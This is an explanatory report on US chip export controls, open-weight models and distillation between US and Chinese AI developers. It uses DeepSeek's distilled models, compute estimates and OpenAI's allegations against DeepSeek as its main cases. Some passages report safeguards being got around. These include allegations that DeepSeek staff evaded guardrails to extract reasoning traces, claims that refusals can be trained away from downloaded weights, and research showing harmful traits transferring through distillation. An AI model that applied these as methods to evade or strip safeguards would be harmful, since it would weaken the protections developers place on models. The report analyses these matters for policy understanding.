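# Open weights and distillation between the US and Chinese AI industries, and what chip controls can still stop

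## Chip controls, open weights and distillation explained

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These export rules, called chip controls, limit who may buy, receive or remotely use the processors needed to train and run large AI models. Washington's stated aim is to slow China's development of competing capabilities, including military ones.

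Capabilities also move between the two countries' AI industries without any chip shipments. Some developers publish finished models for anyone to download. Others train a new model on the answers of an existing one, a technique called distillation. Both routes raise the question of how much it matters who holds the chips.

An AI stack is the set of chips, cloud services, models and applications that together deliver AI. There are now two large stacks, one centred on the United States and one Chinese. Chip controls act on the bottom layer, the chips, while downloads and distillation take place in the model layer. How far downloads and distillation can make up for missing chips depends on what developers need chips for when they make and run a model.

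### How developers make and run a model

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. The US Commerce Department defines weights as numerical parameters that "help determine the model's outputs in response to inputs", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model.

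In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model works through trillions of tokens (usually a word or part of one) and predicts each next token. The training software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. Thousands of chips share this work for weeks and constantly exchange partial results, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip.

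Developers count compute, the amount of calculation, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A rule of thumb gives the compute of a training run:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the weight afterwards takes about four more operations. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, and for those models N counts only the active weights.

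For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a reasonable working figure for Nvidia's H100, would need about 4.4 million hours. Ten thousand such chips would finish in 18 days, and one thousand would take six months.

After pretraining, developers use post-training to shape the model's skills and behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, they again train the model to predict the next token, but on a much smaller set of good example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as maths problems with known solutions, and software adjusts the weights according to each attempt's score. Many models now write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the final answer. This step-by-step text can run to thousands of tokens. RL on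 such models requires generating a great many long attempts, and the 6ND rule does not count the compute used to generate them.

Serving a trained model to users takes about 2N operations per token, since no weights change. For the model above, serving 45 trillion tokens would take as much compute as the whole pretraining run, and a popular service can reach that total. Serving also depends heavily on fast memory, because the chip has to read the weights repeatedly as it generates text. A chip can therefore be mediocre for pretraining and still good for serving, and Nvidia later exploited this difference in its products for China.

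### Why chips became the point of control

Training needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information that people can copy easily, but compute depends on chips, which are physical objects. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces how this difference shaped American policy. Research on scaling had found that performance improves fairly predictably as developers add weights, data and compute together, so a compute budget came to seem a single measure of how advanced a model was. The scholar Ben Buchanan then argued that compute gave the United States an unusually durable advantage over rivals, because the supply of advanced semiconductors is concentrated and governments can police their export.

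The American chips at issue come from a few firms. Nvidia and AMD design them, and factories in Taiwan fabricate them. Officials can license a sale, inspect a shipment and count the units, so they can also limit volume, a kind of rule that is hard to imagine for an algorithm. Under conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026 for one group of chips, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume that goes to customers for use in the United States.

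Regulators applied the same arithmetic to models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, about sixteen times the example above. Gupta and Reddie recount this history as critics because they think compute is a poor proxy for danger.

Compute governance is the wider practice of steering AI development by controlling, counting or monitoring hardware. One common measure used to assess it is capability lag, the time between one group of developers reaching a level of performance and another group reaching it.

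### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, released the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised that rule a year later, describes the 2022 rule as covering advanced computing chips, computers and equipment for making semiconductors. The 2022 rule restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second on these versions. The slower link made them less effective for large training runs but still usable, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

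In October 2023 BIS changed its criteria to a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, roughly its computing power for its size, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. The revision also restricted sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had fewer processing cores but plenty of fast memory, which made it better suited to serving models than to pretraining them. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory itself and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence.

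The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. It would have controlled chips and also the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. In May 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

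According to Becher (2025), *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the US halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the halt three months later. In August, BIS approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the chip.

A larger opening came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), chips bound for China first enter the United States, where a third-party laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25% import tariff. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published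 on 15 January, introduced case-by-case review instead.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports an enforcement official's testimony that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China by 24 February 2026. Reuters later reported licensing data from the House Foreign Affairs Committee showing that approvals for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 covered nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD. These approvals permit shipments, but the figure does not establish how many chips arrived.

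Two gaps in the controls involved chips outside China. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sales to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China need a licence. The headline of Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) calls this closing a loophole, though Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the loophole had ever existed. The other gap was that Chinese companies could rent computing power in places such as Singapore without importing chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computational capacity as a service fell outside the export regulations. That remained the position until November 2026, when a rule described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) extended the controls to overseas data centres.

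### Open weights transfer the whole model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for download, whether or not it also releases the training data and code. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the results of the training without having to repeat it. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example took 4.4 million chip-hours to train, but at two bytes per weight it takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

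Publication is also irreversible in practice. A developer can take down the download page or change the licence for later versions, but a copy already downloaded keeps working without any contact with the developer. The holder can fine-tune it for a new purpose or train away its refusals, and the developer will not see it happen. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's machines. Users reach the model through an app or an API, the interface by which software sends requests to the model and receives its answers, so the developer can close an account or withdraw the model altogether.

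The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights applied only to closed models, so even if fully enforced, it would not have stopped anyone from downloading open weights. Chip controls can still affect what people do with a downloaded model, because serving it to millions of users or doing heavy further training takes a lot of hardware.

### Distillation transfers behaviour

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) proposed treating a trained model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of the particular weights that produce it. A student with different weights, and usually fewer of them, can then learn the same mapping. The aim was to replace a large model, or a group of models whose predictions are averaged, because these may be too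 slow and expensive to offer to many users.

The method relies on the probabilities that the teacher gives to wrong answers. In the paper's example, an image classifier shown a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but one many times larger than it gives to "carrot". That ratio carries information about how the teacher generalises, and a bare label, "BMW", throws it away. At their normal size, however, these probabilities are too close to zero to affect training much. Hinton and his co-authors therefore softened them. A network produces a raw score $z_i$ for each class i and turns the scores into probabilities with a temperature T, which is normally 1:

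$$q_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005. At T = 5 they become 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09, and the student has something to learn from. If $p_i(T)$ stands for the teacher's softened probabilities, $q_i(T)$ for the student's and c for the correct class, the student minimises

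$$L = \alpha\, T^2 \left(-\sum_i p_i(T)\log q_i(T)\right) + (1-\alpha)\left(-\log q_c(1)\right)$$

The first term rewards agreement with the teacher, and the second rewards the right answer where the developer knows it. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with α close to 1, which puts much less weight on the second term. The factor T² offsets the effect of softening, which divides the training signal from the first term by about T². Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms.

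They tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was trained to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the small network's training material. After they corrected one setting, a bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, because it had learned about threes from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

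A language model is also a kind of classifier, whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. It produces a new set of probabilities at every position in the text. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight teacher can read all those probabilities and apply the 2015 loss almost unchanged, provided that the teacher and student divide text into the same tokens. API customers generally cannot do this. APIs used to return token probabilities widely, but many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*).

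What the customer does have is text. For a prompt x the teacher returns tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, and at each position the student can only treat the returned token as having probability 1 and every other token as having probability 0. The loss then shrinks to

$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning. The teacher has taken the place of the human who writes the example answers. Some of the lost information can come back through repetition, because over many sampled answers to the same prompt the frequencies of the tokens approach the teacher's probabilities, but each sample costs another query. Reasoning traces help more. According to Libon and colleagues, they are an especially rich training signal, since the student sees how to break a problem down as well as how it comes out.

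*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If each example ran to 5,000 tokens (a generous guess), one pass over the set would take 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND rule. The single chip in the earlier example could do that much computation in sixteen hours, although in practice the training would need several chips because the model does not fit in the memory of one.

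Comparing this with 4.4 million chip-hours overstates how far distillation can get around chip controls, because it leaves out the chips used to pretrain the student model. Alibaba had already paid for that pretraining and published the weights. Fine-tuning on another model's answers builds on a capable base model, which takes a lot of chips to make. Reuters, in The Straits Times, judges that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. DeepSeek's distilled models provide the best-known measurements of how much of a teacher's skill the student acquires.

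### Permission, breach and theft

Most distillation is uncontroversial because it is authorised. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, the licences of some open-weight models allow anyone to distil them, and the developer of a closed model can give permission.

Unauthorised distillation breaks the terms of use or access rules set by the teacher model's developer. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without its permission. Authorised and unauthorised distillation may involve identical technical steps, so showing that one model learned from another is not enough alone to establish that anyone broke a rule.

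The terms are also disputed. US agencies call unauthorised distillation malicious, and some companies call it an attack. The Straits Times notes that distillation itself is not illegal, though American officials told Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026 that some collection of model output could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against such theft, but made no concrete commitment.

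Stealing weights differs from distillation, although political arguments sometimes conflate the two. A thief breaks into the developer's systems, or gets help from an insider, and takes the model file. As with open weights, the thief then has a complete model that works without the developer, but the developer never agreed to release it. A distiller sends questions through the API like any other customer and keeps the answers, without ever obtaining the weights. Developers therefore need stronger security around the weights to prevent theft and limits on accounts and queries to hinder distillation, since neither measure works against the other threat.

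## DeepSeek's distilled models and what distillation transfers

The clearest measurements of distillation come from a case in which nobody disputes that the developer had permission to use the teacher model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and six smaller models that it had trained on text produced while making R1. DeepSeek owned the teacher, published the weights of all seven models and described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, but that dispute does not affect what the six smaller models learned from their teacher.

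### How DeepSeek trained the students

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It fine-tuned this model on a few thousand long reasoning traces and then applied RL on maths, coding, science and logic problems. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the end of that RL stage served as the teacher and generated several answers to each problem. DeepSeek kept only correct, readable answers that didn't mix languages. This selection, called rejection sampling, left about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation, factual questions and other general material, some of them reused from the training data of its chat model V3.

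The final set had 804,745 samples with an average length of 5,355 tokens. Maths made up 49%, code 26%, and science questions just over 1%.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing open-weight models on the set, in two or three passes. Four were Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba and two were Llama models from Meta, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. This distillation used only text, so an API customer who can read the reasoning traces can do it too. DeepSeek did not train the six models with RL, although it expected RL to raise their scores.

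DeepSeek also went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the same samples, which made it a seventh student, much larger than the other six. It then put the fine-tuned model through a last round of RL to produce the finished R1.

### What the students could do

The table gives DeepSeek's own scores. AIME is an American maths competition for high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science. LiveCodeBench and Codeforces both test competitive programming. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces ratings, and "B" stands for billion weights.

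| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
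| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Teacher checkpoint | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 1687 |
| V3-Base after fine-tuning on the same samples | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 1746 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but well below it on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. Plausibly, a way of working through maths problems fits into a small model more easily than broad scientific knowledge does. But the training set was weighted so heavily towards maths that the scores cannot show whether the student lacked capacity or science examples. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), posted in January, claims that the 7B student beats GPT-4o "across the board", but its own table has GPT-4o slightly ahead on GPQA.

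AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. DeepSeek averaged its scores over 64 attempts at each question, which reduces the effect of sampling luck but does not make the test broader. Some outside evidence suggests the result is reproducible. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, from the OpenThoughts project, describes a 32B model trained on about a million public reasoning examples that matched DeepSeek's 32B distilled model on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

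### Distillation against RL on the same base model

DeepSeek also tested whether distillation beats training the smaller model directly with RL, which these scores alone do not show. It trained Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 RL steps on maths, code and science problems. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the model wrote over five million answers in total. DeepSeek then compared the result with its distilled model, which started from the same base model.

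| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation alone | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

RL can only reinforce good reasoning that the model already produces occasionally. DeepSeek's early attempts to apply RL to a 7B model and a 16B model brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the answers grew longer and more repetitive. Another run, on a 7B maths model, reached 22.3%, far below the distilled 7B model's 55.5%. The large model could find methods by trial and error that the small ones rarely found, and fine-tuning the small models on its worked examples passed those methods on.

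DeepSeek tried one RL recipe on the 32B model, and a better one might narrow the difference. A developer can also distill a model first and then apply RL. *Technical Report on Slow Thinking with LLMs* (2025) applied RL to DeepSeek's 1.5B student and reached 39.33% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.9% in DeepSeek's table. The two scores come from different teams and differ by about three questions, and similar gains have not always held up when other researchers repeated the tests.

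### The compute that distillation saves

The rule from the previous section, 6 × N × D, gives the cost of fine-tuning the 32B student. Two passes over the samples come to 8.6 billion tokens:

$$C_{\text{distillation}} \approx 6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.6 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Three passes would bring this to 2.5 × 10²¹. For pretraining, the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a data set of 18 trillion tokens for the model series. If the 32B model saw all of it, then

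$$C_{\text{pretraining}} \approx 6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.8 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is between 1,400 and 2,100 times as much. The next table converts these figures into chip-hours at the earlier working rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and adds the teacher's side. Only the figure for turning V3-Base into R1 is DeepSeek's own, and it counts hours on Nvidia's H800.

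| Work | Who did it | FLOP | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 million (estimate) |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million (estimate) |
| Turning V3-Base into R1 | DeepSeek | not published | 147,000 (reported) |
| Fine-tuning the 32B student | DeepSeek | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ | 1,100–1,700 (estimate) |

Sixty-four chips would finish the fine-tuning in about a day, but only because Alibaba had already pretrained the base model. Distillation therefore saves on post-training. DeepSeek's 147,000 chip-hours cover training the RL-only forerunner R1-Zero, creating the samples and training R1 itself. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour, they cost $294,000, excluding the pretraining of V3-Base. On these figures, post-training took about 6% of the chip time needed to make R1 from scratch. If DeepSeek had copied all of R1's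 reasoning from another developer's model, it would have saved at most that 6%, plus what it spent on failed experiments and the time its researchers took to develop the method. The share is larger for a developer that spends more of its compute on RL.

The RL run on Qwen2.5-32B is a closer comparison because it started from the same base model as the student. DeepSeek did not publish how much compute it used. If the answers were as long as the samples, the model generated about 27 billion tokens, with 2N operations to generate each token and 6N to train on it. The total is 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly three to four times as much as distillation took. The difference in chip-hours is probably larger, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory when generating text. For a model of this size, distillation saved a moderate amount of arithmetic and gave a far better result, but only because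 a much larger model had already done the search.

### How few examples are enough

Other researchers soon got strong results from far smaller training sets. *s1* (2025) describes a model made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples distilled from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking through its API. The model scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, 93.0% on MATH-500 and 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's 32B distilled model, trained on 800 times as many examples, scored 16 points higher on AIME but less than three points higher on each of the other two tests.

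The 1,000 examples account for only part of these scores. Alibaba had already post-trained the Instruct version, and the s1 researchers also intervened while the model was answering. When it was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to its trace, which made it continue and often recheck its work.

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison because it starts from the Qwen2.5-32B base model. The researchers had R1 answer all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, then fine-tuned the base model on the answers. The fine-tuned model outperformed models trained from the same base with RL alone, which had needed much more data and compute.

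At 5,000 tokens per example, one pass over 1,000 examples takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 40 minutes of one chip's time at the rate used above. So little text cannot teach a model mathematics. The model had probably already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and the examples probably taught it to use that knowledge by working at length, checking intermediate results and trying another approach after a failure. DeepSeek similarly concludes from its RL experiments that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. A thousand queries is also a very small order for an API customer, so a developer that wants only this kind of improvement does not need a large campaign.

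### What changed after the imitation models of 2023

Two years earlier the evidence had pointed the other way. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Human raters found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that their training data did not cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual accuracy. The researchers concluded that developers of open models would gain more by building better base models than by imitating closed ones.

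Reasoning traces changed what the student imitates. An ordinary ChatGPT answer gives the conclusion with perhaps a short explanation, and a weak model can learn to sound like that without learning to reach the conclusion itself. A trace shows the intermediate work, including wrong turns and how the teacher noticed them. The student may be able to predict each small step, and can use the same habits on a new problem. This is also why some American developers now hide their models' traces.

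Besides using traces, DeepSeek trained on about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly thirty times the largest set of 2023, and could check most of the answers before using them. Volume alone does not explain the improvement, since s1's 1,000 examples come to only about five million tokens if they are of similar length. Better base models probably matter a great deal, which fits the conclusion of 2023. The tests also differ, because maths and programming problems reward method more than memory and have answers that a computer can check. DeepSeek's results do not show that distillation has become a good way to give a small model facts that it never learned in pretraining.

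### The size of the student and the quality of the teacher

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) studies these limits more generally. Its researchers trained many students from many teachers and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss, the measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

$$L_S \approx L_S(N_S, D_S, N_T, D_T)$$

Here N_S is the number of weights in the student and D_S the number of tokens used for distillation, while N_T and D_T are the teacher's weights and training tokens. The student improves with more weights and more distillation tokens. A better teacher helps only up to a point, beyond which improving the teacher further makes the student worse, an effect called the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, its probabilities become harder for the student to match, and eventually this mismatch outweighs the benefit of the teacher's better predictions.

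The study also compares distillation with ordinary training on the same budget. When a suitable teacher already exists, or when one teacher will serve many students, distillation gives the better model up to an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up. A developer that would have to train a teacher for a single student generally does better to train the student directly. Anyone who distils a rival's model avoids this problem because the rival has already trained the teacher.

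These experiments measured next-token loss, and the students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, so the formula does not carry over directly to maths scores or to fine-tuning on text. DeepSeek's results are consistent with it on student size. The Qwen students all learned from the same samples, and their AIME scores rose from 28.9% at 1.5 billion weights to 72.6% at 32 billion, though going from 14 to 32 billion added only three points. The Llama 70B student did no better on AIME than the Qwen 14B one, so what a base model learned in pretraining matters as well as its size.

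### Whether a student can pass its teacher

None of the six students matched the finished R1 on any test in the table. Their reasoning samples, however, were generated by the earlier checkpoint, and the 32B student came close to matching that model. It scored within two points of the checkpoint on AIME and 1691 to its 1687 on Codeforces.

After fine-tuning on the same samples, V3-Base outscored the checkpoint that generated most of them on AIME (78.1% to 74.0%) and Codeforces (1746 to 1687), but scored half a point lower on MATH-500. The AIME difference is little more than one question, so the evidence is modest. Still, there is good reason to expect a student to outperform its teacher, because rejection sampling removes the teacher's wrong answers and leaves training data that is better than its average output. DeepSeek had also mixed in other data, which may account for part of the gain.

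This kind of filtering requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it cannot supply solutions the teacher never finds. Further RL can take a student beyond its teacher, but the developer then has to pay for chips again. DeepSeek's paper concludes that advances beyond existing models may still need stronger base models and larger-scale RL. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who had distilled o1 similarly warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by the providers of more advanced models, according to The Straits Times.

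### Skills that need many steps and tools

An AIME problem takes one answer, but an AI agent works over many turns, running a program, reading the error message, editing a file and trying again. R1 was a poor teacher for such work. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, acknowledges that R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. The January version also reports that R1 was weaker than V3 at calling software functions and at conversations of several turns. Nearly all of the 800,000 samples contained a single turn, so the students' high scores provide almost no evidence of whether agentic skills transfer.

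Developers have since tried to distil them. The Straits Times describes a February 2026 paper in which researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems. The researchers then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. This shows that the practice exists, but it is not a comparison of teacher, student and RL-trained rival like DeepSeek's.

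Agentic skills may transfer less easily, because a student trained on records of successful work sees only the situations that the teacher got into. When the student makes a mistake of its own, it may face a situation that none of the records cover, and such mistakes add up over a long task. RL addresses this directly by letting the student practice and experience the consequences of its own actions, but it requires software environments and many long attempts, which take chips. Fine-tuning on a teacher's records first may still greatly reduce the practice needed, because the student then succeeds sometimes and RL can reinforce those successes.

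### Whether safety behaviour transfers

Distillation passes on only what is in the samples, which may not include the original model's safety behaviour. DeepSeek taught R1 much of its caution in the last round of RL, which included 12,000 questions about harmful content. A separate model, trained on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored R1's answers to these questions. DeepSeek had made the 800,000 samples before that round, so the six distilled models could not learn from it. The round also lowered R1's score on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. According to the January version of the paper, safety training made R1 refuse some of the test's questions, and it scored 63.7% when it would otherwise have scored above 70%.

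The student's starting point matters too. Meta had already trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests before DeepSeek fine-tuned it. Guo and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning of a public model can compromise its safety protections. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that the distilled model performed worse on safety tests than the original Llama model. A distiller can cause this unintentionally, because answers collected to improve maths and coding will include few refusals, and the distiller will probably discard those as failed answers.

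A model can acquire some traits from another model's output even when the text doesn't mention them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers acquired the same trait. Harmful tendencies also transferred, even after the researchers had filtered the data. The effect appeared when teacher and student shared the same base model and generally failed when they did not. A Chinese developer that trains a Qwen or DeepSeek model on answers from an American closed model is using a different base, so it should not expect its model to pick up the teacher's safeguards this way. It would have to put them into the training data or add them afterwards.

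## OpenAI's allegations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek trained its six small distilled models on output from its own model, R1. A separate dispute, over whether DeepSeek trained R1 on output from OpenAI's models, began soon after R1 came out and has since drawn in a congressional committee and three US security agencies.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. OpenAI had launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and showed users only a summary of its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 matched o1 on AIME 2024 but was far behind on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (30.1% to 47.0%). On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in a style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from anonymous models. DeepSeek had caught up in about four months using chips that Nvidia had cut down for export,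 and copying was one obvious explanation.

### The first accusations

OpenAI first opened an investigation with its partner Microsoft into whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, and privately began raising concerns, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat* goes further, reporting that both companies alleged DeepSeek trained R1 by distillation. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, likewise reports that they claimed DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT.

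Neither company published account records, prompts or outputs that outsiders could compare with R1. Gizmodo called the complaint ironic because OpenAI had itself taken web content without permission. That may affect how much sympathy OpenAI deserves, but it isn't evidence about whether DeepSeek copied its models.

### The House committee's report

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan panel on competition with China, published the report *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. It said DeepSeek staff used aliases, bought dozens of accounts and paid through international banking channels to hide who they were.

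The committee based this finding on a letter from OpenAI and on meetings with American AI executives, who said they had "high confidence" in the claim. It kept the letter on file and published only one paragraph of it, in which OpenAI makes four claims.

OpenAI's most serious allegation is that DeepSeek employees got around guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs. If these were o1's hidden traces, DeepSeek would have had the kind of text that a student model learns most from. But OpenAI did not name the model, say how much text DeepSeek obtained or explain how it linked the activity to DeepSeek's staff.

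OpenAI also wrote that R1's reasoning structures and phrases resembled those of its own models. Outsiders can read R1's reasoning traces but not o1's, so they cannot repeat the most important comparison. Any resemblance could also come from OpenAI model outputs that DeepSeek had collected from the web.

The third claim is that DeepSeek employees used OpenAI models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. Grading passes on much less information than copying a full solution, though it can still shape a model. Some grading has an innocent explanation, since DeepSeek reports in its paper that it used GPT-4 Turbo to judge answers on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. That explanation would not cover using the same model to select training data, and only OpenAI's records could show which use OpenAI's staff saw.

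Finally, OpenAI thought it likely that DeepSeek had made synthetic data with leading open-source models. This would not breach OpenAI's terms at all.

The committee quoted OpenAI's terms of use, including a ban on automated data extraction, to support its view that DeepSeek broke the rules. Breaching those terms is a contractual matter, and the committee cited no court ruling that would make it theft. Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), nevertheless dropped the qualifier "highly likely" and presented the unlawful training as fact.

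The report adds an official judgement to January's accusations, but little independent evidence. Claims Journal (2025) noted that the committee had drawn on testimony from OpenAI, which competes with DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek's account of its training data

DeepSeek gave its most detailed public answer when *Nature* published the R1 paper on 17 September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, and that DeepSeek clarified details in response to the reviewers, including what kinds of data it had used.

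According to the expanded paper, DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not intentionally include OpenAI's output in the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining.

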